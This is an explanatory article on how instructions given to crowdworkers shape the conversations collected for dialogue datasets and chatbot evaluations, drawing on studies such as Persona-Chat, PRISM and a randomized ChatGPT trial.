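# How instructions to crowdworkers shape the conversations in dialogue datasets and evaluations

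## What are conversation instructions, and what could they change?

Conversation instructions are the directions a researcher or company gives to crowdworkers, people who take small paid jobs through an online platform, for holding conversations. The transcripts are used to train or help test dialogue systems, which are programs that converse, such as chatbots. The researcher or company that posts the job is called the requester. The directions can be a single line, such as "get to know each other", or several screens that set a subject, a role to play, a purpose and a minimum length.

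Crowdworkers have these conversations because a requester pays them to, and they talk in the way they think the requester wants, though the transcripts can look like ordinary conversation. The relevant studies vary greatly in how well they can show how much the requester's wording changes what workers say.

### How a requester buys a conversation

For years, the best-known place to pay crowdworkers for a conversation was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Much of the research on dialogue datasets ran on it, and its term for a unit of paid work, Human Intelligence Task (HIT), is still used. In *DialCrowd 2.0*, Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) presented a toolkit for building HITs. It includes a template for tasks in which a worker talks with a dialogue agent and the requester uses the conversation to train or assess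 the agent. They note that the instructions are the first thing a worker sees on opening the task.

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's help pages for workers, a worker picked a HIT from a list and accepted it, which started a timer, then did the work as instructed and submitted it. The requester had 30 days to approve the work and pay for it, or to reject it, for instance because the worker had not followed the instructions. Requesters could add a bonus for good work, and they owned whatever the worker had typed.

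The requester who wrote the instructions also decided whether the worker got paid. A rejection could also cost the worker future jobs, because requesters screened people by their record. For the dialogue game in *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* (2021), the requesters admitted only workers with more than 500 completed HITs and an acceptance rate above 99%. Someone who had just passed the 500 mark could have only about five rejections and still qualify. Workers in that position have good reason to look for what the requester wants.

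Requesters also have to decide who the worker will talk to. *Improved Instruction Ordering in Recipe-Grounded Conversation* (2023), which recruited workers through the platform Prolific, found it inefficient to pair them for conversations about cooking. One worker might wait a long time for the other to join, and some partners were slow or quit. The paper studied three arrangements: two paired workers, only one of whom could see the recipe; a single worker who typed both sides; and a worker with a model. Instructions can also shape what the worker believes about the partner. For *Taskmaster-1* (2019), a dataset of conversations between users and an assistant, the requesters told crowdworkers that they would be talking to a digital assistant, but hired staff with two hours of training played the assistant.

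Researchers then use the transcript to train a model or to evaluate one. A model trained on it learns to imitate the conversation, so it can pick up habits that the instructions produced in the workers. An evaluation covers only what the workers bring up, so if the instructions keep them off a subject, the test will not show how the model handles it.

### Rating questions and other ways to steer a worker

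Conversation instructions govern how a worker talks. They are separate from rating questions, such as "Which speaker sounds more human?", which the worker or someone else answers afterwards to judge the conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the source of that example, discusses the two under separate headings. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chatted with a bot for 10 to 20 minutes about an assigned scenario, and the interface replaced the instructions with survey questions only after the chat ended.

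Instructions for chatting and instructions for judging replies are not always separate. In one method that Smith and colleagues tried, the worker chose between two candidate replies after every message, and the chosen reply became the bot's next line. A worker who keeps picking the more interesting reply could end up in a different conversation from one who keeps picking the more human reply, even if both read the same instructions on how to chat.

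Requesters also steer conversations in other ways, usually several at once. They can use software to enforce rules. In Persona-Chat, a dataset in which workers play characters, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, capped messages at 15 words and had the interface return an error to anyone who copied the character description. Default text can also steer a conversation. Participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence people's opinions, read instructions to explore their own views on a topic with the chatbot as a discussion partner, and found an opening message to that effect already typed in the text box. They could edit the message, but anyone who sent it unchanged started the conversation in the requester's words.

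Examples need particular care because they appear within the instructions and can be mistaken for part of the wording. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, and identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers for each dataset. On average, 73% of the examples followed that pattern, as did about 61% of what the workers then wrote. ClariQ, a collection of clarifying questions for dialogue systems, was the closest of the 14 to conversation. In ClariQ, 72% of the examples and 85% of the training data contained "are you", "would you" or "do you".

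A pattern might recur because it suits the task, not because writers copy the examples, so the same team also ran a small test. Graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks from instructions with and without examples. On the task about how long events last, 68% of the questions written with examples used the phrase "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. On the other task, the share using "what is the name" fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The test had only ten participants, and they wrote questions rather than holding conversations. Still, the drop on both tasks is large enough that anyone comparing two sets of instructions should check whether the examples differ too.

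Requesters also shape the data through pay and by discarding work. In *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments*, they paid workers $0.25 for each successful round of the game, with bonuses for longer runs of success. They then read every dialogue and removed those that plainly broke the instructions, for example by guessing too early, which reduced the collection from 5,804 dialogues to 5,617. Such filtering removes a strategy from the dataset even when the instructions failed to stop workers from using it. Smith and colleagues dropped all the ratings of any worker whose messages averaged fewer than three words, or who opened with a greeting when the set-up had already supplied one. A reader of the finished data may credit the instructions for the full phrases and the lack of repeated greetings, though filtering helped produce both.

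### What Smith and colleagues say instructions change

Under the heading "Conversation instructions to raters", Smith and colleagues write that the precise instructions "will clearly have large effects", and they list five things the instructions might affect.

One is the topic. They contrast Persona-Chat, which asked workers to get to know each other, with Wizard of Wikipedia, which asked them to "have a knowledgeable conversation". Another is strategy. A requester who wants a bot to produce unsafe replies can point workers towards open questions on sensitive subjects and away from swearing. A third is length, because a short conversation cannot show whether a model retains what it learned early on. A fourth is style, which they illustrate by contrasting workers told to be adversarial, meaning to try to make the system fail, with workers who are not. Finally, they say that the wording of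 the instructions affects how well workers understand the task, and therefore the quality of the conversations.

The list is sensible, and much of what follows takes it item by item. But Smith and colleagues assert these effects by citing earlier work and do not test them. The item on length also differs from the others because it is about what a longer conversation can reveal about a model, not whether a sentence in the instructions makes workers talk for longer.

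Their own experiment varied something else. They compared five ways of collecting judgments:

- rating one model after each of its replies
- rating one model at the end of the conversation
- choosing between two models' replies at every turn
- choosing between two whole conversations that workers had held with models
- choosing between two whole conversations that each model had held with itself

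In every conversation between a worker and a bot, the worker received two sentences describing a persona, the first message was "Hi!", and the conversation ended once each side had spoken six times.

The choice of rating method mattered a good deal. One comparison pitted BlenderBot3B, a chatbot with extra training on dialogue, against a version without that training. When workers chose reply by reply which they would prefer in a long conversation, BlenderBot3B won 93% of conversations. When they compared whole conversations on the same criterion, it won 70%. These chatbots date from before 2022, so the percentages are little guide to current ones, but the study's design is still relevant. Because the conversation instructions never varied, the gap between 93% and 70% is evidence about rating methods but not about the effects on the list.

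### Four grades of evidence

Studies of instructions fall into four grades, according to how well they separate the wording from everything that came with it.

The strongest method is *random assignment of instructions*. The requester writes two or more versions and assigns them to participants at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did this in a four-week trial with ChatGPT. Each day, one group was to talk about anything they liked, another about a personal topic and a third about a non-personal topic. The free-choice group spent an average of 6.02 minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, compared with 5.12 for the personal group and 4.92 for the non-personal group. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, later used a language model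 to sort the trial's conversations by subject. Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the free-choice group and a negligible share in the non-personal group.

Even this grade has limits. The personal and non-personal groups received a new prompt every day along with the general instruction, so the trial measured their combined effect. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained in the analysis after dropouts and exclusions, some for using the chatbot too little. If one kind of instruction drove more people away, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

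Another method is *replacement of one version by another*, in which the requester rewrites the instructions partway through and compares the conversations before and after. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, analysed such a change, and theirs is the study that Smith and colleagues cite on strategy. This method has the advantage of keeping the platform and the task the same, but workers gain practice over time, and those who return may be the ones who are good at the task. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of experience and self-selection alongside that of the new wording. The pool of workers can also shift for no visible reason. When Smith and colleagues had workers rate one model at a time, the scores depended heavily on the day of collection, so they ran all four of their models simultaneously.

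A *comparison across datasets* is weaker still, though it is often the only evidence available. In an invented example, one requester tells workers to "chat casually" and another tells them to "have a thoughtful conversation". Messages average 9 words in the first dataset and 21 in the second. The wording could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two jobs. The first requester capped messages at 15 words and paid a flat fee per conversation. The second set no cap, paid by the hour, admitted only people who had passed a writing test, and paired them with a chatbot that wrote long replies. Now suppose the second requester repeats the job and randomly assigns each worker one of the two phrases. Messages average 19 words with "chat casually" and 21 with "have a thoughtful conversation". In that set-up the wording accounts for 2 words, and the other 10 words of the original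 gap came from the other differences. Collecting more transcripts for the original datasets would have measured the combined effect more precisely without separating the effect of the wording.

Datasets from different years can also differ in whether people or AI wrote the text. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* mentions a 2023 study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their jobs. Comparing a 2018 dataset with a 2023 one may therefore partly mean comparing people with language models.

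*Audits and anecdotes* make up the last grade. An audit inspects tasks as workers see them. For example, *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021), which Smith and colleagues cite on comprehension, looked for faulty instructions on Mechanical Turk. An anecdote is a requester's own impression. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, remark that an extra line telling workers both to ask and to answer questions "seemed to help". Neither kind of evidence measures how much different wording would change the conversations, though an audit can establish that bad instructions are common, and a requester who has read hundreds of transcripts may well be right about what improved them.

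## How far do instructions decide what people talk about?

The loosest instruction a requester can give is to chat about anything. Researchers long used it to test open-domain chatbots, which have no set task or subject. When a team at Google introduced one called Meena in 2020, they wrote that such a chatbot "can engage in conversation on any topic". Doğruöz and Skantze (2021), in *How “open” are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, found that when Google let workers choose what to talk about, nearly all of their conversation was small talk.

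### Small talk by default

Doğruöz and Skantze sorted conversations by speech event, meaning the type of conversation as a whole, such as gossip or making plans. The same topic can come up in different speech events. Two people talking about football might be gossiping about a player, complaining about last night's match or arranging to go to the next one.

The categories came from Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter, who published them in 1996. They had asked 48 university students to log their daily conversations for a week, which produced 903 diary entries. Doğruöz and Skantze give the total number of speech events as 39, although their own lists name only 29. They arrange them in three groups:

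- informal or superficial talk, such as small talk, gossip, joking around and catching up
- involving talk, such as complaining, conflict, breaking bad news and talking about problems
- goal-directed talk, such as making plans, persuading someone, giving instructions and asking a favour

Study I used conversations that Google had published from its evaluation of Meena. Google had not explicitly told its crowdworkers what to talk about. The chatbot opened with an informal greeting such as "Hi!", and the conversation had to last 14 to 28 turns. Google had also collected 100 conversations between two people, under mostly the same instructions.

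Two annotators independently read the first 50 conversations with Meena and the first 50 between people, and gave each a main speech event and, if they wanted, a second. Both chose small talk as the main event for 44 of the conversations with Meena and 49 of those between people. Of the other six conversations with Meena, they agreed that one was joking around, disagreed about three, and left two without a category because the worker seemed to be running a Turing test to find out whether the partner was a machine. The most common second label was "getting to know someone", which at least one annotator added to 30 of the conversations between people and 14 of those with Meena.

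People made small talk even more consistently with each other than with Meena. The conversations between people are more informative because a chatbot can't explain the small talk in them. Workers talking to Meena might have assumed it could manage nothing harder, or its replies might have kept steering them back to small talk. Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that the cause is mainly "how the conversations are arranged".

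Besides lacking that instruction, the two speakers were strangers who would probably never talk again, and they had a greeting to respond to and a limited number of turns. Strangers cannot catch up or reminisce, whatever a requester tells them. Doğruöz and Skantze compare the situation to waiting at a bus stop, but note that even there people can talk about their shared surroundings. Since every worker had the same lack of guidance, its effect cannot be separated in Study I from the effect of being paired with a stranger. The link to the instruction is an inference, though a reasonable one.

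Some evidence suggests that strangers can get past small talk when told to. In a small follow-up, Doğruöz and Skantze had one tester pursue 16 different speech events with a chatbot and with a stranger. More recently, Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and then had five minutes to share it by text message with either an AI or another participant. The researchers told the partner to be supportive and empathetic. Participants with a human partner rated the emotional support, on average, about as highly as they had expected to, which suggests that the pairs got past small talk. But neither experiment included a group told simply to chat, so they do not show how much the instructions changed what people talked about.

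A hundred conversations is a small sample, and it came from one requester's task. Even so, if the 50 conversations between people had been a random draw, a count of 49 would put the true share of small talk at roughly 90% or more. A bigger worry than sampling error is the definition the annotators used, "a kind of talk to pass time and avoid being rude", which could cover a paid chat with a stranger on nearly any subject. Readers might disagree about whether a conversation about favourite novels is small talk or a serious conversation. The two annotators agreed on the main label for 94% of the conversations, but two people who both use the same broad label most of the time will often agree anyway.

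### PRISM's three instructions

Study I gave no instruction, whereas *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used three. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through the platform Prolific. In November and December 2023, these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers wanted to learn how people from different backgrounds judge a model on contested questions, so they needed conversations about such questions, as well as neutral ones for comparison.

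Each participant was asked to hold six conversations, two of each type. The table gives the instruction wording and example topics for each type.

| Type | What participants could talk to the model about | Topics tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | "anything. It is up to you!" | Popular culture; recipes and cooking; travel recommendations |
| Values guided | "something important to you or that represents your values", for example in work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture | Managing relationships; job search; religion and spirituality |
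| Controversy guided | "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country" | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity; the Israel–Palestine conflict; abortion |

To find the topics, Kirk and colleagues used software that turned each participant's opening message into a list of 768 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar numbers. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering program to find places where many messages lay close together. The program found 22 clusters, and GPT-4 Turbo named each one from its typical phrases and most central messages. The clusters contained 70% of the opening messages. The other 30% were too scattered to fit any cluster, so the topic results do not describe them.

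For each of the 22 topics, the researchers then used a regression to estimate how the probability that an opening message belonged to the topic varied with the conversation type and the participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion. Each coefficient is a difference in probability from a baseline group. Suppose, for example, that 1% of baseline conversations open with abortion and the coefficient for controversy-guided conversations is 0.04. Then about 5% of controversy-guided conversations by otherwise similar people would open with abortion. Each person contributed several conversations, so the researchers allowed for similarities between the same person's conversations when calculating uncertainty.

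Conversation type was significantly related to 21 of the 22 topics. The exception was climate change, possibly because it fits all three instructions. People can argue about it, care deeply about it, or just ask a factual question about it.

The examples in the values instruction also seem to have influenced what participants talked about. The instruction listed work, religion, and family and relationships, and the topics most clearly associated with it were job search, religion and spirituality, and managing relationships. Parmar and colleagues found that workers reuse the patterns in examples, which suggests the match is more than coincidence, although participants might well have chosen the same topics unprompted. Testing the same instruction without the examples would show whether they made a difference.

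The controversy instruction gave no examples, so participants had to think of a dispute themselves, and current events probably helped them. Data collection began about six weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the Israel–Palestine conflict became one of the topics most associated with that instruction. The same instruction would probably bring up other disputes in another year, so a requester can ask for controversy and still have little control over which disputes people choose.

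What people talked about also depended on who they were. With conversation type held constant, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and participants from the US asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. Two requesters could therefore give identical instructions and get conversations about different topics because they recruited different people.

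### Did the instruction prompt the topic, or only label it?

Each PRISM participant was supposed to complete all three types of conversation, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the differences between types. This is a big advantage over comparing separate datasets. Some participants missed the quota because of technical problems, misunderstanding or losing count, but Kirk and colleagues also released a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people who had equal numbers of each type.

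But participants picked the type themselves before writing each opening message, so they also picked the order. Someone who already wanted to ask about abortion could choose "controversy guided" because it fitted the question, and the instruction would then have labelled the topic without prompting it. The quota limits this problem, because a participant who arrived with one question in mind still had to think of topics for five more conversations, including a second controversial one.

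But the quota creates its own problem, because participants who know they will spend four conversations on values and controversies may save the unguided ones for lighter subjects. They might discuss recipes and travel as a break from abortion and religion, and a group who saw only the unguided instruction might behave differently. "Unguided" participants had also received plenty of guidance from a survey just before the conversations, which asked them to describe their core beliefs, write instructions for how an AI should behave, and rate the importance of various qualities in a model.

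For these reasons, PRISM does not provide an exact measure of how much the instructions affected what people talked about, though they may well have had an effect. The analysis also covers only opening messages, so it does not show whether a conversation that began with religion stayed on that topic.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Random assignment avoids the problem of participants choosing their own type of conversation. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week trial with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) that randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and also to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch and paid them $100 for completing the study.

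People in the open-ended group read the instruction "Please start by discussing any topic." People in the other two groups received a prompt each day and were told to begin by repeating it to the chatbot. A personal prompt might be "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." A non-personal one might be a request for help explaining inflation to a child, or for a three-day itinerary for Paris. Everyone was told to talk for at least five minutes, and the button for moving on appeared only then. People in the prompted groups were told they could stay longer and change the topic.

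Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed the resulting 31,857 conversations, about 32 per person over 28 days. They had GPT-4o summarise each conversation in one sentence and a smaller model assign each summary to one of 15 categories. In the personal group, the main categories were emotional support and empathy, casual conversation and small talk, and advice and suggestions. In the non-personal group, they were conceptual explanations, idea generation and brainstorming, and advice and suggestions. Emotional support was more than four times as common in the personal group as in the open-ended group.

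This is the best evidence in this section that conversation instructions change what people talk about. Participants had to send a sentence that somebody else had written, and ChatGPT replied to it. The size of the difference is therefore less surprising than if they had only been given a general request to "be personal", which they would have had to interpret themselves.

The categories even follow the wording of the prompts. Of the 28 non-personal prompts, ten are requests for ideas or help with brainstorming, and idea generation was one of that group's main categories. Another three are requests for help explaining something. Some non-personal prompts touch on private life, such as whether to confront a noisy neighbour or how to turn down an invitation politely, but emotional support was still negligible in that group. Asking for practical help may lead to a practical conversation even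 when the subject is personal, which would fit Doğruöz and Skantze's distinction between topic and speech event.

Phang and colleagues write that both prompted groups largely followed the distribution of their instructions. They base this on the overall mix of topics, not on a count of how many people began with the day's prompt. The method could also miss changes of topic within a conversation. If someone repeated the prompt, discussed it for three minutes and then moved on to a television series, a one-sentence summary might mention only the prompt. The mix also includes some conversations outside the daily task, since participants could use their accounts as they liked.

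The researchers did not get this result by removing people who went off topic. They excluded participants for reasons such as missing several days in a row, skipping surveys, sending too few messages or using the wrong mode, but not for leaving the subject. Many people dropped out of the trial, though, and if those who disliked their prompts were among them, the remaining participants may have followed their prompts more closely than the full group would have.

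The prompts also changed how emotional the conversations were. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional signs, such as a participant sharing problems or seeking support. These signs appeared more often in the personal group, in both the participants' messages and ChatGPT's replies. The researchers expected this because they had chosen the personal prompts to steer people towards their feelings. Part of the difference may come from the prompt text itself, since a participant who repeats the prompt's request to reflect on a treasured memory has already sent a fairly emotional message.

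### The same freedom with a different partner

Doğruöz and Skantze inferred from the human pairs that most of the small talk came from the arrangement of the conversation, not from the partner. The open-ended group in the ChatGPT trial makes it possible to check this part of their argument, because the partner changed while the arrangement stayed nearly constant.

The researchers had told ChatGPT to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" in the engaging voice and "formal, composed, and efficient" in the neutral voice. Phang and colleagues found that, among people who could talk about anything, those with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to make small talk. Fang and colleagues found similar patterns across the whole trial. Conversations with the neutral voice contained more requests for advice and explanations than those with the engaging voice. People who typed were more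 likely to want step-by-step guidance or help drafting and editing a document.

So the partner does matter, at least when its manner or the medium changes a lot. Someone editing a document has good reason to type rather than speak, and people reply differently to a cheerful voice than to a formal one. This does not refute Study I, where people talked in much the same way to a chatbot and a human partner, since both partners communicated by text with a stranger who knew little about them. But it limits how far that result generalises. When an instruction leaves the topic open, people seem to decide what to talk about partly from their impression of who or what they are talking to.

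Within the open-ended group, small talk made up a larger share of conversations among people who used ChatGPT more. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so this could just mean that people who enjoy chatting with ChatGPT do more of it.

### Assigning a topic to a control group

Some persuasion experiments from 2026 use topic instructions to have one group discuss the issue being studied and another group discuss something else.

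In *DeliberationBench*, the main group talked with a chatbot about an assigned policy topic. The control group's only instruction was to have a short conversation "about travel destinations, or anything related to travel". Besides the topic, the instructions differed because only the main group's gave the conversation a purpose and the chatbot a role. In Goldsmith and Baxter's terms, the requester asked the main group for something like a serious conversation and gave the control group a classic subject for small talk. Isolating the effect of the topic would require a travel group with the same purpose and the same role for the chatbot.

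*Just the Facts* (2026), which tests how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, uses much more similar wording in two of its control conditions. One group read that they would discuss their views and experiences with the American medical system. Another read the same text with "firefighters" in its place. The AI then opened the conversation with a matching question. In the medical condition, it asked for a quick overview of the person's experiences with doctors, hospitals and medication. Another opening message asked whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

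A direct question probably steers people more strongly than a line of instructions, because ignoring it would be rude. In this design the question and the instructions always change together, so it is impossible to tell which of them keeps people on the subject. This hardly matters to the experimenters, who only need the groups to talk about different things, but it matters more to a requester who wants to copy the instruction into a task where the worker writes the first message.

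### What is open about an open-domain conversation?

Given a free choice of subject, Meena's testers made small talk in 2020, while PRISM's participants in 2023 leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture. These results are hard to compare directly because Doğruöz and Skantze sorted conversations by type and Kirk and colleagues sorted them by topic, so a relaxed exchange about holiday plans could be small talk in one study and travel in the other. The invitations also differed, as Meena opened with "Hi!" while PRISM's instructions were to "ask, request or talk", which sounds more like an offer of help. And 84% of PRISM's participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product, so many of them probably had some idea of what to ask one for.

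The instruction to "chat about anything" lets crowdworkers raise any subject, but their choice depends on who they are, what they think the partner is good for and what else the requester has just asked them to do. The instruction is therefore not a neutral way to learn what people naturally discuss.

Doğruöz and Skantze suggested that developers either call their systems "small talk chatbots" or test them on a wider range of speech events, with a context and clear instructions for each. The name suited some chatbots of 2020 but would describe ChatGPT poorly, since people in the trial used it for explanations, advice and editing. The advice about testing has held up better. An open-domain system may respond on any subject, but if the conversations in its evaluation cover only a small part of what people might want from it, the results apply only to that part. In PRISM, the ranking of models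 also changed with the type of conversation.

A requester who wants variety therefore has to ask for it, with a quota like PRISM's or a list of prompts like the one in the ChatGPT trial. Both methods brought in subjects that people would probably have rarely chosen on their own. But people may then discuss things that don't interest them much, which Phang and colleagues list among the limitations of their trial. For example, someone who asks for help planning a dinner party because that is the prompt for day 18 may not care much whether the menu is good.

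## What do workers do when told to play a persona?

In persona-based chat, the requester gives each worker a few sentences describing a character and asks them to talk as that person. The worker has to decide how much of the character to reveal, and whether to use the description's wording or their own. In Persona-Chat, the best-known dataset of this kind, some workers talked about themselves too much and some copied their character descriptions. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* explains what the requesters did about each problem.

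### How the requesters collected Persona-Chat

The requesters split the work into separate jobs on Mechanical Turk. In one, workers invented 1,155 characters, or personas. Each persona needed at least five sentences of no more than 15 words, and the requesters told workers not to include personal information about themselves. Workers saw one example, about a vegetarian swimmer whose father "used to work for Ford". Several of the personas printed in the paper also give a parent's job, such as a father with a car dealership or a mother who is a doctor. Nobody tested whether the example prompted these details, but Parmar and colleagues' findings on copied patterns make it plausible.

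In another job, the requesters paired workers at random and gave each a different persona from the pool. Neither could see the other's persona. The requesters deliberately kept the instructions short, asking workers to play the character, "chat with the other person naturally" and try to get acquainted. Partners took turns sending messages of at most 15 words. Each had to take at least six to eight turns, with the minimum set at random for each conversation. The job produced 10,907 conversations.

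These limits leave workers little room to do anything but convey their persona, since each has five facts to fit into about seven short messages. Conversations averaged 14.9 messages, just above the 14 required by an average minimum of seven turns each, so most pairs seem to have stopped soon after they were allowed to.

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva et al., 2019) describes a competition built on the dataset and calls the task "meet-and-greet", with "shallow topics and quick context switches". One of the dataset's conversations, printed in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026), moves from vintage cars to wrestling, crowds, exercise and country music in seven messages. Strangers who can talk about anything tend to make small talk even without personas, and the personas gave these workers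 plenty of material for it.

### The line about asking and answering questions

In an early study, the requesters noticed that workers talked too much about their own personas, so they added an instruction to "both ask questions and answer questions of your chat partner". They had the impression that this helped, but they don't report counts of questions or self-description before and after the change. They also paid a bonus for high-quality conversations, which could have made workers more attentive whatever the instructions said.

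To see what the extra line might change, suppose a worker's persona is "I have two cats. I drive a school bus. I want to learn Italian." The partner opens by saying that they are training for a marathon.

A worker told only to chat naturally and get to know the partner might reply to a mention of a marathon by saying that it sounds tough, then add that they drive a school bus. When the partner mentions early mornings, the worker answers that their two cats wake them up anyway, and in the next message says that they want to learn Italian. Every message is friendly, but the worker has now used every fact in their persona and has learned nothing about the marathon.

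With the extra line, the worker might ask where the race is. The partner says Rome and asks what the worker does for a living. The worker mentions the bus, says they have always wanted to learn Italian, and asks whether the partner speaks any. The requesters presumably wanted this kind of exchange. But a worker in a hurry can also follow the line by adding a question to each fact, as in "I have two cats, do you have any pets?" The subtitle of *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* has the same form: "I have a dog, do you have pets too?"

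The requesters also told workers not to copy the persona's sentences, but this rule would change the wording more than the content. If the interface rejected "I drive a school bus", the worker could write "I take kids to school every morning".

The paper also mentions an instruction the requesters did not use, "try not to talk about yourself, but about the other's interests". A worker who followed it might ask about the marathon throughout and never mention the cats. The partner might enjoy that conversation more, but it would be little use for training a model to express a persona. The requesters needed workers to talk about themselves, but less than they had at first.

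### Three remedies for copying

The requesters worried that workers would repeat the wording of their personas even if asked not to. A model could then find the right reply by matching words, without learning how a person's traits come up in conversation.

The researchers told workers not to trivially copy the description, and used simple text matching to show an error message when they did. They also had a new set of workers rewrite the personas. Each new sentence had to give "a related characteristic that the same person may have", so "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". If a rewriter reused any but the most common words, the software warned them and asked for another version. For a father who worked for Ford, "My dad worked in the car industry" was acceptable, but "My dad was employed by Ford" was not, because it repeated the company's name.

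The instruction and the error message affected workers as they chatted, but the rewriting did not, because those who held the conversations saw only the original personas. The researchers substituted the rewritten ones later, when they trained and tested models.

In the main test, a model read a conversation up to some point and tried to pick the real next message from 20 candidates. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows how often four models chose correctly with no persona, with the speaker's original persona, and with the rewritten one.

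| Model | No persona | Original persona | Rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Starspace, which learns which words go together | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Profile Memory, which also looks for relevant lines of the persona | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Key-Value Profile Memory, which also consults past conversations | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

The original persona nearly doubled the baseline's accuracy, but the rewritten one didn't improve it. The conversations were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the persona text. Workers' messages evidently still shared many words with their personas, despite the instruction and the error message.

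Some of this copying was harmless, since a worker whose persona has four children will probably say "children" when the subject comes up. Rewriting the personas also changed their content, because someone can like basketball without caring about Michael Jordan. This may explain part of the drop for the models that could use more than exact words. The paper does not compare conversations collected with and without the error message, so there is no way to tell how much copying the message prevented.

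Profile Memory did gain a little from the rewritten personas, and training on them helped. Trained on the original personas, it scored 47.3% on tests with original personas and 30.2% on tests with rewritten ones. Trained on the rewritten personas, it scored 50.9% and 35.4%. The researchers suggest that it had to learn more than word overlap. Rewriting the personas made the data more useful for training but didn't change how workers talked.

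### Did workers still talk mostly about themselves?

The same test gives some idea of how self-focused the finished conversations were. The baseline model's accuracy at predicting a message fell from 21.4% with no persona to 18.1% with the partner's persona, which should have helped if speakers often took up each other's interests. The researchers believe accuracy fell because most speakers focus on their own interests, and they add that the instructions certainly skew such a result.

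Another result in the paper, however, suggests that workers do respond to what their partner says. The researchers also had workers chat with a model under almost the same instructions, without telling them that the partner was a machine. Using only the worker's messages, a simple program could distinguish the model's persona from a random one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the model had no persona, the program did no better than chance, so the workers must have been responding to the model's messages about itself. But the program identified the worker's own persona 94% of the time, which is consistent with workers talking mainly about themselves while still replying to their partner.

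### Playing a character and being oneself

Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed criticism of assigned personas in *RealPersonaChat*, where they argue that people who talk as someone else are likely to sound unnatural. They collected 14,000 Japanese conversations in which people talked as themselves. Each of the 233 participants wrote ten sentences about their own life. The researchers let them choose their topics and asked them to have enjoyable conversations of at least 30 messages.

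The researchers compared the result with JPersonaChat, a Japanese counterpart to Persona-Chat whose speakers played translated personas. They measured the share of words in each message that also appeared in the speaker's persona. For people talking as themselves, the share was 2.6% for nouns and 3.8% for content words (which also include verbs, adjectives and adverbs), compared with 14.6% and 13.6% for people playing a character.

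The size of the gap depends heavily on an adjustment for persona length. The real personas were about 2.9 times as long as the assigned ones, which gave them more words to match, so the researchers divided the shares for people talking as themselves by that ratio. Without the adjustment, those shares would be about 7.6% of nouns and 10.9% of content words. Some correction is reasonable, but dividing by the full ratio assumes that matches rise in proportion to persona length, and common words probably appear in short and long personas alike. People who played characters used more persona words either way, but perhaps not four or five times as many.

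Yamashita and colleagues also had 60 crowdworkers read 30 conversations from each dataset. When shown two personas and asked to pick the speaker's, readers were right 82% of the time for assigned characters and 61% for people talking as themselves. The average satisfaction score was 4.03 out of 5 for conversations between assigned characters and 4.29 for those between people talking as themselves. Scores for coherence and informativeness were almost the same. The researchers did not ask readers how natural the conversations were, so their description of the persona talk as unnatural is based on the word counts.

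The two groups differed in more than whose persona they had. Conversations in *RealPersonaChat* were more than twice as long, and the same two people talked up to 40 times, with an average of about nine. People who had already talked several times had less need to mention basic facts about themselves, such as having a child in the fourth grade. This comparison across datasets therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from telling people to play a character.

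### Self-centred workers or self-centred models?

Much of the criticism of self-centred persona chat is about models rather than workers. In *COSPLAY*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe models trained on Persona-Chat as egocentric. When asked about its family, one model replied that they were okay "but I like to sing in the park". Xu and Li's team blame researchers' efforts to make models stick to their personas, and think that people balance telling and asking well in everyday conversation. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar complaints from users. Some found that a bot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona, and some felt that the chat was almost scripted.

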